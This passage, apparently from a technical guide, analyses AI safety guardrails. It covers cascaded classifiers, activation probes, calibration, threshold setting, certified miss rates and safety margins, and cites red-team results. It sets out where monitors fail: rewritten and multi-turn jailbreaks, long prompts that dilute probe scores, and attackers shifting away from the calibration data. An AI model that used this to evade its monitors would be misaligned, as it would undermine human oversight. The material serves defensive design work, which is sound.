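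Sharma and colleagues cite OpenAI's description of a cascade in which a fast first-stage model determines whether content is about biology at all, and a more compute-intensive check runs only on content that is. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for attempts to get harmful content. A topic is usually easier to recognise than an intention, so a topic filter can be simple and still send most of the relevant traffic to the second stage. But it also sends harmless content, such as biology students' homework, and the cascade's running cost depends on how much of the product's traffic is about biology. A topic filter is therefore attractive for a general assistant but nearly useless for a laboratory's research assistant, where almost every exchange would go to the second stage.

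### Adding a probe

Since the first stage used most of the cascade's computing, the obvious saving was a cheaper first stage. For the fourth design, the team replaced it with a linear probe. At each token *t*, the probe takes the base model's activations from every layer, joined into one long list *ψ*<sub>*t*</sub>, and calculates

*z*<sub>*t*</sub> = *W*<sup>⊤</sup>*ψ*<sub>*t*</sub> + *b*,  *p*<sub>*t*</sub> = *σ*(*z*<sub>*t*</sub>).

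*W* holds one learned weight per activation, and *b* is a learned constant. The result *z*<sub>*t*</sub>, called a logit, can be any number. The function *σ* converts it into a probability of harm, and a logit of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5.

Running a probe on a model's activations takes very little computation. The team's example is Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe that reads all of them needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guardrail model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

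A probe this simple can produce a high score at a single token for no good reason. The team therefore trained it on the average of the last *M* logits,

*z̄*<sub>*t*</sub> = (1/*M*) Σ<sub>*k*=0</sub><sup>*M*−1</sup> *z*<sub>*t*−*k*</sub>,

and found that *M* = 16 worked best. If fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores +8, the average is −3.25 and the text still counts as harmless. A harmful passage has to keep scoring high to raise the average. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number per conversation.

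The harder problem is that the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Two replies might share the same harmless opening, after which only one turns harmful. Every token in that reply is labeled "harmful", and every token in the other is labeled "harmless". With an ordinary loss that weights all tokens equally, the probe minimizes its loss on the shared opening by predicting a 50% chance of harm, although nothing in the opening is harmful.

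The team solved this by weighting each token's loss by the probe's own score:

*L* = Σ<sub>*t*≥*M*</sub> *w*<sub>*t*</sub> *L*<sub>BCE</sub>(*y*, *σ*(*z̄*<sub>*t*</sub>)),  *w*<sub>*t*</sub> = exp(*z̄*<sub>*t*</sub>/*τ*) / Σ<sub>*s*≥*M*</sub> exp(*z̄*<sub>*s*</sub>/*τ*).

As before, *L*<sub>BCE</sub> measures how far a prediction is from the label *y*. The weights *w*<sub>*t*</sub> add up to 1 and are largest where the probe's harm score is highest. The constant *τ*, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the weights concentrate there. The table shows the calculation for a harmful exchange reduced to two positions, a harmless opening and a harmful passage.

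| | Opening | Harmful passage |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged logit | −4 | +3 |
| Loss before weighting | 4.02 | 0.05 |
| Weight | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Loss after weighting | 0.004 | 0.049 |

Without the weights, almost all the loss comes from the opening, and training would push the probe to score innocent text as harmful. The weights make the opening's contribution very small. In a harmless exchange, the same weights concentrate the loss on false alarms. If the averaged logit rises to +3 at any position, that position gets nearly all the weight and has a loss of about 3.05. This suits streaming, where one flag is enough to end a reply.

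Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks on recorded red-team data, and together they reduced it further. They also did better than the training method of the 2025 classifiers. The probe that read every layer let through about 1.4% of the attacks, and probes that read fewer layers let through more.

In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange as the base model writes. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two logits:

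*z*<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 *z*<sub>classifier</sub>.

If the probe gives +1 and the classifier gives −3, the final logit is −0.8, or a probability of 31%. The classifier's output can outweigh the probe's, but only if the classifier is confident enough.

The team ran this system for a month on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of the total. The probe raises too many false alarms to block on its own, but it works well as the first stage of a cascade.

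### Testing the robustness claim

The table compares the four systems, with the compute of the separate checks set to 100. The intervals are based on the assumption that high-risk vulnerabilities are rare, independent events.

| System | Relative compute | Vulnerabilities / queries | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval | Production refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.010–0.032 | 0.073% |
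| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.001–0.032 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.003–0.021 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.0001–0.028 | 0.050% |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the newest of the four systems is the most robust. It has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability, and the interval around it includes the oldest system's rate. If these two systems were equally robust, chance alone would still favour the newest by at least this much about 15% of the time.

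The evidence for reading prompt and reply together is somewhat better. The three later systems all do this and together had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in about 695,000 for the separate checks. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 4.5% of the time. The result is suggestive, but it depends on pooling three different systems after the results were known.

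The systems in this comparison also guarded different models, a problem that more queries would not fix. The separate checks guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems guarded Claude Opus 4, and the last one guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team doubts that this made much difference, because the 2025 study had found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. That is reasonable given the earlier replay test, in which refusal training made only a small difference to attack success, but the finding may not hold for newer models, whose refusals may be better or worse.

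For the last two systems, the team also replaced four of the eight red-teaming questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave red-teamers sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably helped the red-teamers, so the newer systems may look weaker than they are. The effort behind each attempt also varies, because one person may send thousands of small variations while another plans each query carefully. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system, and the only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

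The saving in compute is much more certain. The last system uses about one twenty-ninth as much compute as the separate checks, and nothing in the red-teaming suggests that it is less robust. Its refusal rate of 0.05% is slightly higher than in the two systems before it. Anthropic describes this rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, but that is relative to the 0.38 percentage points of January 2025. The updated separate checks had already cut refusals to 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the exchange classifier, the cascade or the probe.

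### Why correlated errors matter

When either of two checks can block and each misses 10% of harmful exchanges, they miss 1% together if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss exactly the same exchanges. For two checks with the same miss rate *g*, the joint miss rate is

*P* = *g*² + *φ g*(1 − *g*),

where *φ* is the correlation between their misses, 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. With *g* = 10%, a correlation of 0.2 gives a joint miss rate of 2.8%, and 0.5 gives 5.5%. By this formula, the misses of the two language-model judges in Yang's test had a correlation of about 0.44.

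In a strict cascade, the second check receives only what the first one flags and makes the final decision, so the system blocks harm only when both checks flag it. If each check misses 10% of harmful exchanges, the cascade misses 19% when their errors are independent and 10% when their errors are identical. Independent errors still help reduce false positives. If each check wrongly flags 5% of harmless exchanges and their errors are independent, the cascade wrongly blocks only 0.25%.

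A cascade can therefore never catch more harm than its first stage passes on. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector from Alibaba that illustrates this. Adding YuFeng-XGuard as a second stage raised precision, the share of flags that were correct, from 95.16% to 98.33%, but the share of harm caught stayed at 95.16%. The percentages fit a small test with 62 harmful items, of which the system caught 59, so the second stage only reduced the false positives from three to one. On a larger set of harmless replies, it cut the rate of wrongful blocks from 0.215% to 0.056%.

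Sharma and colleagues set the first threshold of their earlier cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of their internal red-team examples, so that the first stage would miss little harmful content. Their final system also keeps the probe's score in the decision after escalation. It is therefore less strict than a cascade in which the second stage decides alone, and the probe and classifier can compensate for errors they do not share.

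The probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier ranked recorded jailbreak attempts less similarly than two text classifiers of different sizes did, even though all three had learned from the same data. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of the two text classifiers, and it used less compute.

This is good evidence that the probe adds something, but it doesn't give a joint miss rate, because it measures the correlation between rankings and *φ* in the formula is the correlation between misses. The team chose the weights for each average on the same data it used to measure success, which makes every pair look slightly better than it would on new attacks. The recorded attackers also had not been trying to beat a probe.

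### Probes from other companies

*PGuard* tests a more elaborate probe on Alibaba's open Qwen models. The probe reads three layers of the base model and learns how much weight to give each layer at each token. One version judges every token separately. Two others keep a running summary of the earlier text, which helps most on replies. With the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the average F1 on replies was 79.5% for the first version and 86.0% for the better of the other two.

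Those results are close to what separate guardrail models achieve. In the same tests, Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 83.0% on replies, the version of Qwen3Guard for finished replies scored 86.6%, and YuFeng-XGuard scored 88.1%. On prompts, PGuard scored 83.6% and Qwen3Guard-Stream 83.4%.

PGuard also flagged unsafe replies early. Of those it caught, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the reply and 92.3% within the first fifth. The activations also carry information about the prompt, so some early flags probably reflect a suspicious request more than what the base model had written by then.

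PGuard reduced the tokens per second produced by a 122-billion-parameter base model by only 0.82% to 2.26%, depending on the version and prompt length. Running a large separate guardrail raised the total serving cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the base model alone. Most of PGuard's remaining slowdown came from coordination rather than arithmetic. In one version, letting the base model continue while the scores were being transferred from the graphics processor cut the slowdown on the 9-billion-parameter model from 2.94% to 1.16%.

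PGuard's thresholds are too strict for a general chat product to block everything it flags. It flagged about 7% of prompts in a sample of ordinary chatbot conversations that its developers counted as harmless, and Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged almost 10%. Both cover many kinds of harm, so comparing them with Anthropic's 0.05% for weapons alone isn't fair. But the gap still shows why a probe like PGuard needs higher thresholds or a second stage.

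A probe can also be better than a text guardrail at finding harm inside a long task. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters for Reflection AI's Beam, a model with 501 billion. Beam often works as an agent, in sessions where most steps are harmless but a few may not be, so the researchers had a language model split each session into chunks, such as one request or one action, and label every chunk. A refusal after a harmful request is labeled harmless, so the probe's score should fall again when Beam declines to help.

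Each detector had its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. The probe, which reads activations, then caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a general language model prompted to judge the text, caught 72.7%. The probe is specialized for this task, so the gap doesn't prove that activations contain more information than text. Kimi K3 also had only one call per chunk, while the language model that produced the labels had several.

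The ranking changed on single requests. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless sessions, the probe wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless cybersecurity questions, while the three text classifiers flagged between 0.13% and 0.27%. The probe also caught more harmful requests at that setting, but the text classifiers did better when Alfano and colleagues compared the detectors at equally low false-positive rates. The case for a probe is therefore weaker for a product that mostly answers one-off questions than for one that runs agents for hours.

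Their measurements also show that a calculation that takes very little compute can still cause a noticeable delay. The system released each token only after its score arrived. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing one of Beam's four graphics processors, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and output per second fell by 4.8%. With a fifth processor dedicated to the probe, output fell by only 0.6%. But the extra processor means paying for a quarter more hardware, and output per processor falls by about 20%.

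### What a probe gives up

A probe works with only one base model. Anthropic's probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and would be meaningless on another model's. PGuard's developers have to choose layers and retrain for each new base model, even within the same family. Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard can stay in place when the base model changes, although the developer should still retest it. A company that rents its base model through an ordinary web service usually can't access the activations.

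The probe also depends on how the base model interprets the request. If the base model treats a disguised request as harmless, its activations may contain little for the probe to detect. *PGuard* gives deep role-play and fictional framing as possible examples, and its tests did not include attackers who adapt over several turns. A separate text guardrail classifies the text independently of the base model, though it can also fail on the same request.

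Anthropic argues the opposite, that internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the final output. Google's results support this for only some attacks. On a set of known jailbreaks, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 2.4% of harmful prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to act as a classifier, missed 8.7%. On attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. Flash also did better on attacks that developed over several turns, missing 13.5% compared with the probe's 26.3%.

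Long prompts can defeat a badly designed probe. Google's simplest probe averaged its scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request inside a huge block of code had almost no effect on the result. It missed 99.1% of such attacks. The selected probe, trained only on short prompts, averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average, which cut the misses to 3.0%. Training a more conventional probe on long prompts gave similar accuracy overall but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

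Google also gets its best results by combining a probe with a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe lets a prompt through when its score is very low, flags it when the score is very high, and sends only the uncertain cases to Flash. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than using either model alone, although the margins of error overlap. This design saves more compute than a cascade that forwards every suspicious prompt, but Flash can't correct the probe's mistakes on prompts with very low or very high scores.

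A probe followed by an exchange classifier is the best-supported choice for a company that trains or hosts its own base model, especially at high volume. The pharmacy probably rents its model, so it would do better with a separate guardrail that reads the prompt first and then each sentence of the reply together with the prompt. If it later hosts its own model, it can add a probe and use the separate guardrail only on the exchanges that the probe flags.

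## Setting a starting threshold

Once the guardrail can read the right text, the operator has to decide what score should trigger a flag. The operator can base this threshold on how serious each kind of mistake is, on an acceptable flag rate for ordinary traffic, or on a limit on missed harm.

### From two words to a score

Before a language model writes a word, it gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, a number that is higher for likelier tokens. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, take the logits of the guardrail's two possible answers, "unsafe" and "safe", and ignore the rest:

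*p* = exp(*z*<sub>unsafe</sub>) / (exp(*z*<sub>unsafe</sub>) + exp(*z*<sub>safe</sub>)).

This is a two-way softmax, so only the difference between the logits matters. If they are equal, *p* is 0.5, and if the "unsafe" logit is 2 higher, *p* is 0.88. The model computes both logits anyway, so the score requires almost no extra computation.

An adjustable threshold works less well for a guardrail that writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning has already determined the verdict by the time the model gives it. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found that 99.8% of one such guardrail's scores were practically 0 or 1, so moving the threshold between them changes few verdicts. When Na allowed the guardrail to flag only 1% of harmless content, its catch rate fell to about a tenth of its original level.

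### Why the score is not yet a probability

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the guardrail is right: of all exchanges that score 0.8, 80% should be harmful. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error. It sorts *N* verdicts into bins *B*<sub>*m*</sub> by the model's confidence in them, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

ECE = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> (|*B*<sub>*m*</sub>| / *N*) · |acc(*B*<sub>*m*</sub>) − conf(*B*<sub>*m*</sub>)|.

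If a guardrail assigns 95% confidence to a bin of verdicts and 80% of them are right, that bin contributes a 15-point gap between confidence and accuracy.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration error of nine guardrails. The lowest averages were 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on replies, and several models made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. WildGuard classified a set of jailbreak prompts well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports the same problem in a newer model, Qwen3Guard, which was among the strongest classifiers tested but had unreliable confidence and made many errors at over 90% confidence.

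Some of the miscalibration comes from shallow cues. When Liu and colleagues gave Llama Guard a single space as the prompt, it assigned "safe" a probability of 75.5%. When the prompt was just the word "unsafe", the probability fell to 18.2%. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 also rated a blank reply 62.9% likely to be safe after a harmless prompt and 16.4% after a harmful one, although a blank reply is harmless in both cases.

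The simplest fix is temperature scaling. The developer divides both logits by a constant *T*, chosen so that the scores fit a set of labelled examples. With *T* = 2, a lead of 2 for "unsafe" becomes a lead of 1, and the score falls from 0.88 to 0.73. In Na's tests, a single temperature cut one guardrail's error from 4.3% to 1.5%. But the gains were small when Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on one small dataset and applied it to others, and one model's average error on replies rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. The labelled examples should therefore come from the product's own traffic if possible.

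They should also reflect its base rate, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a developer calibrates a guardrail on a test set that is half harmful, and an exchange scores 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. In a product where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the prior odds are about 10,000 times lower than in the test set, so the odds for this exchange are about 0.0099 to 1. The probability of harm is about 1%. (This assumes that harmful and harmless exchanges each look the same in both places, which is only roughly true.)

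Temperature scaling never changes which of two exchanges scores higher, so an operator who sets the threshold by counting errors on labeled examples can skip it. It matters when the score has to be an accurate probability, as in the cost rule.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be a calibrated probability that an exchange is harmful, *C*<sub>FP</sub> the cost of a wrongful block and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a miss. Blocking costs (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>FP</sub> on average, because it is a mistake only if the exchange is harmless. Letting the exchange through costs *p* *C*<sub>FN</sub>. Blocking is cheaper when *p* *C*<sub>FN</sub> > (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>FP</sub>, which rearranges to

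*p* > *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is 0.01. Exchanges just above it are 99% likely to be harmless, but the guardrail still blocks them under this rule.

The 0.01 threshold applies to the real probability of harm. For the guardrail calibrated on the test set in which half the examples were harmful, it corresponds to a raw score of about 0.99. An operator who set the raw score threshold to 0.01 would block a great deal of harmless traffic.

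Few operators can say how much harm a miss does, but they can use the rule in reverse to see what a given threshold implies about the relative harm of each error. A threshold of 0.5 on a calibrated probability implies that a miss and a wrongful block are equally bad, and few people would defend that for nerve agents. A wrongful block can also be the worse error. If the pharmacy's guardrail blocks a parent whose toddler has swallowed iron tablets, the harm may be far greater than that of answering someone who made the story up. If the wrongful block is nine times as harmful, the threshold for such messages should be 0.9. The harm from each error also varies between products and users, and depends on what the system does with a flag.

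The rule treats each exchange as independent. It doesn't account for attackers who reword a blocked request and try again, so it probably understates the value of catching them early.

### Rare harm, bans and human review

Even a much better guardrail than the hypothetical one at the start would still raise mostly wrong flags. Suppose that 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, and that the guardrail catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises about 1,095 flags, of which 95, or under 9%, are right.

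An operator who banned an account after one flag would therefore issue about ten or eleven bans over harmless exchanges for every ban over a harmful one. For 90% of the bans to be correct at the same catch rate, the guardrail could wrongly flag only about 11 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges, or roughly one in 95,000. Waiting for a second flag helps less than it seems to, because the same users tend to trigger false positives repeatedly. For example, a toxicologist who is flagged once will probably be flagged again the next day.

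Human review is more realistic. At three minutes each, 1,095 flags take about 55 hours to review, and about one in twelve is a harmful exchange. Nearly all of this work comes from false positives. Doubling the false-positive rate would add 1,000 reviews, whereas catching every harmful exchange would add five. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a security team that screens 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. A false-positive rate of 1% sends about 500 legitimate emails a day to analysts, and a rate of 1.5% sends about 750. A test on equal numbers of legitimate and phishing emails would hardly show the difference between these rates.

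One suggestion is to reserve harsher actions for higher scores. An analyst reads an email if at most 10% of legitimate emails score that high. A specialist takes over if at most 1% do, and the system blocks the email automatically only if at most 0.5% do. Staff can undo the block.

Another option is to let the guardrail decide the cases it is confident about and refer the others to someone else. When Na's guardrail referred the least confident half, its error rate on the remainder fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. This approach depends on the guardrail's confidence being well calibrated. In *UniGuard* (2026), a version without the calibration training scored well on the cases it decided itself, but only because it would have referred most cases. An accuracy figure for such a system is hard to interpret without the share of cases it refers.

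### Fixing the flag rate on ordinary chats

Developers often set a threshold by choosing how much ordinary traffic they are willing to flag, which avoids having to weigh the harm of missed attacks against that of false alarms. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calibrated most of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. To do this with 100,000 conversations, a developer sorts them by score and sets the threshold at the hundredth highest score. The developer then runs the guardrail on a set of known attacks to measure the share it catches.

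Setting the threshold by the flag rate on ordinary conversations avoids the need to label 100,000 chats. Almost all of these conversations are harmless with respect to weapons, so the flag rate is nearly the false-positive rate. Setting different guardrails to the same flag rate also makes comparisons fair, since any guardrail can catch more attacks by flagging more of everything.

For the first Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while meeting several limits on how many queries the system flagged. Compared with the unguarded model, the system could flag at most 0.5 percentage points more of WildChat's multi-turn queries and 5 points more of OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. On single-turn WildChat queries, the limit was 5% in total. The OR-Bench limit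 matters because a guardrail can refuse very little everyday chat and still refuse most questions about chemistry.

The flag rate in production will differ from the rate on the public dataset. The separate checks and the exchange classifier both had thresholds set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, but they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's production traffic, respectively. The WildChat rate overestimated both production rates, which differed from each other by almost a factor of two.

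A starting threshold can also be too low. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set five guardrails to flag 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat. At those thresholds, they flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public chat dataset, after the same filtering. LMSYS-Chat-1M had more English, and 28% of its prompts contained markers where someone had removed personal details. Raising the thresholds until the guardrails flagged only 1% of LMSYS-Chat-1M increased the number of requests gpt-oss-safeguard let through on one 344-request test from 162 to 270.

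Small samples add to the uncertainty. If a guardrail flags 10 of 10,000 conversations, the measured rate is 0.1%, but because of chance the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. A public dataset is good enough for comparing guardrails, but to set the threshold, an operator should run the guardrail on its own traffic for a while without blocking anything, and then adjust.

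### Limiting the miss rate

The catch rate is an estimate too, usually from a much smaller sample. Statistical risk control takes this into account. The operator names a maximum miss rate *α* and an acceptable chance *δ* of being wrong, and looks for a threshold that satisfies

P(true miss rate ≤ *α*) ≥ 1 − *δ*.

The probability refers to the luck of the draw in collecting the labelled examples, called the calibration set.

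A guardrail with a true miss rate of *α* has a (1 − *α*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of catching all of *n* harmful examples. Setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for *α* gives a 95% upper bound on the miss rate of a guardrail that catches them all. The bound is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or about 3/*n*, so showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1% takes about 300 harmful examples without a miss. If there are misses, the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact calculation from the binomial distribution, gives the number of examples required.

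| Misses in the calibration set | Harmful examples needed to certify 1% with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

With 299 examples, the threshold can be no higher than the lowest score among them, so one oddly worded example may determine how much harmless traffic the product blocks. An operator with 773 examples can ignore the three lowest scores, which usually allows a higher threshold and fewer wrongful blocks.

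*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) compares this with a weaker guarantee, that the error rate stays below the limit on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. For a 1% limit on misses, the weaker guarantee needs only 99 clean examples. But an operator has only one calibration set, and with 99 examples and the threshold at the lowest score, the true miss rate still has a 37% chance of exceeding 1%. For severe harms, the stronger guarantee is worth the extra data.

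Limiting one kind of error also doesn't limit the other, and no threshold can keep both low if the scores don't separate harmful conversations from harmless ones. Schirmer and colleagues limited false alarms and used Llama Guard's scores to monitor red-team conversations. False alarms stayed within the limit, but the monitors caught less than 80% of the harmful conversations. On another dataset, with a classifier trained for that task, the monitors caught nearly all the harmful examples.

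Limits on false positives are easier to certify, because harmless examples are plentiful. Bista and colleagues collected 2,000 legitimate emails and gave each new email the value

(1 + number of legitimate emails that score at least as high) / 2,001.

For a 1% limit, the system flags an email when this value is 0.01 or less, which happens when at most 19 of the 2,000 score at least as high. This is the weaker guarantee, which holds only on average.

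Tests of the ranking method on three classifiers revealed a practical problem with general-purpose models. When prompted for a phishing probability, Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 different numbers, and GPT-4o used 10. Many emails shared a score, so a threshold could only move in large jumps. For Claude, a threshold tuned in the ordinary way for a 1% false positive rate flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails in the test, and temperature scaling did not change that rate. The ranking method lowered it to 0.8%, but the share of phishing emails caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, that share fell from 88.7% to 56.4% because the next available threshold was far too strict.

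Running GPT-4o three times with some randomness and averaging the answers produced 105 different scores. This method had a catch rate of 73.2% and flagged 0.5% of legitimate emails. Three runs triple the cost of every check, so a guardrail with accessible logits is usually better value.

### Guardrails that answer only "block" or "allow"

Some guardrails return no score to compare with a threshold. Anthropic's public interface does not return token probabilities, and neither do OpenAI's reasoning models, so an operator who prompts such a model to act as a guardrail gets only a one-word answer. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) adjust the guardrail's instructions instead, searching for a system prompt that passes as much harmless content as possible while its certified miss rate stays below *α*.

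CPS, the simpler of the two procedures, generates 20 prompts from training data and tests each on separate certification data. Because testing 20 prompts makes it more likely that one passes by luck, each must pass at a confidence level of 1 − *δ*/20. At the paper's *δ* of 10%, certifying a prompt at a 1% miss rate would take 528 harmful examples without a miss. Among the prompts that pass, CPS picks the one that allows the most harmless content.

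CPS fails if none of its 20 prompts is good enough. In each of up to 20 rounds, the second procedure, CRISP, rewrites one certified prompt to allow more harmless content and one uncertified prompt to catch more attacks. This search could gradually overfit to the certification data. CRISP therefore checks a prompt against those data only when the prompt already looks safe on the training data, and the check usually reveals only that the prompt passed. CRISP stops if it reaches the number of failed checks that the statistics permit.

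Jawad and colleagues tested limits of 10%, 20% and 30%, mostly on prompt injection. CRISP found a certifiable prompt in all twelve prompt-injection set-ups, and CPS did so in eight. The table shows results for GPT-5.4 mini on documents that may contain hidden instructions. It includes PIGuard, a classifier trained for the task, for comparison.

| Guardrail | Attacks missed | Harmless documents allowed |
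|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 38% | 93% |
| CRISP, limit 10% | 1% | 78% |
| CRISP, limit 20% | 14% | 85% |
| CRISP, limit 30% | 18% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 15% | 86% |

They also repeated the experiment on 50 random splits of the data, with GPT-4o mini as the guardrail. At the 20% limit, CRISP certified a prompt in 49 splits, and all 49 prompts stayed below the limit on new test data. At the 30% limit, it certified a prompt in all 50 splits, and all 50 stayed below the limit. The average miss rates were 9% and 15%, so the procedure was stricter than necessary.

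The guarantee held, but few consumer products could accept the error rates. With the 10% limit, the guardrail blocked 22% of harmless documents, hundreds of times the flag rate that Anthropic allows on ordinary chats. For now, the method suits an internal tool where a person reviews blocked documents. Operators who can access the logits should use them.

### The assumption that attackers break

All these guarantees assume that future examples come from the same distribution as the calibration set. This assumption is weak for harmful prompts, because attackers look for prompts unlike those in the calibration set.

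If the two distributions differ by at most *ε* in the probability they give to any kind of example, the limit of *α* becomes *α* + *ε*, as Bista and colleagues note for false positives. The same arithmetic applies to misses. Suppose an operator has certified a miss rate of 1% for the attacks that existed when it collected its examples, and someone then publishes a jailbreak that always works. If a fifth of next month's attacks use it, the guardrail will miss about 20.8% of attacks.

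The calibration set is rarely a fair sample of harmful exchanges. Operators mostly know about the ones that an earlier check caught, so the set is missing the ones that no check catches.

Jawad and colleagues let an attacker try up to 100 variations of each of 30 attacks. CRISP's prompt with the 10% limit failed on at most 7% of the attacks, while a prompt from an ordinary optimiser failed on 80% within 40 tries. This is encouraging, but the variations came from a fixed list not designed to beat CRISP. With that model and limit, CRISP's prompt also allowed only 58% of harmless documents, and a guardrail that strict is hard to get past even if it is poor at telling attacks from harmless documents.

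A limit on false positives is more trustworthy than a limit on misses because ordinary users aren't trying to get flagged. Their habits still change, so the operator has to recalibrate from time to time. Operators can reasonably rely on a certified false-positive rate for planning and treat a certified miss rate as the best case.

### How wide to make the safety margin

An operator who doubts the measured miss rate can widen the safety margin by setting the threshold lower than the measurements require. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the margin for that model's cybersecurity classifiers is much larger than in any earlier launch.

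The main argument for a wide margin is that the guardrail can still catch a harmful request when a jailbreak slightly lowers its score. Suppose the threshold is a logit of 0 and a jailbreak lowers a harmful request's score from 3 to −1. The request gets through. With the threshold at −2, the guardrail would flag it, along with every harmless request that scores between −2 and 0. A jailbreak that lowers the score by 10 would get past either threshold, so a wide margin offers little protection against the strongest jailbreaks.

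In June 2026 Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users for more than two weeks. In Anthropic's tests, other models found the same vulnerabilities, and even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin. This is the company's judgement of its own safeguards, but the comparison with weaker models supports it. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

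A wide margin also lets a developer release a model before its classifier is precise. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), because waiting for a better classifier would have delayed access for everyone else by weeks or months. Blocked questions went to a less capable model, so a false positive was less disruptive to the user than a refusal would have been.

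A wide safety margin mostly affects people with legitimate questions, such as patients trying to understand a lab result. In August, about two months after the launch, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained it. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Most of the earlier blocking had therefore compensated for an imprecise classifier, and better training made it unnecessary. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it published no miss rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much the wide margin had improved safety. Professional work in virology and toxicology remained blocked.

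The base-rate example of a million exchanges gives a rough estimate of how many more harmless exchanges a safety margin blocks for each additional harmful one it catches. Suppose a lower threshold raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. The guardrail then blocks about 4,000 more harmless exchanges. It already catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones, so it can catch at most five more, which means at least 800 wrongful blocks per extra catch. An operator could reasonably accept that ratio to block help with a biological weapon, particularly if blocked users still get an answer from another model, but it would be absurd for insults.

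## Adjusting the threshold to the product and the user

A homework helper for children and a writing tool for crime novelists may run on the same base model, but they need different thresholds. Two users of the same product may need different thresholds too. For example, a request for a working exploit is routine from a penetration tester but more worrying from someone with no connection to security work.

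### Products that need different strictness

The social network X allows consensual adult sexual content if it is labeled, while some Reddit communities restrict it. Ding and colleagues built a benchmark, FlexBench, to test how well guardrails adapt to such differences, and trained a guardrail, FlexGuard, to adapt to them.

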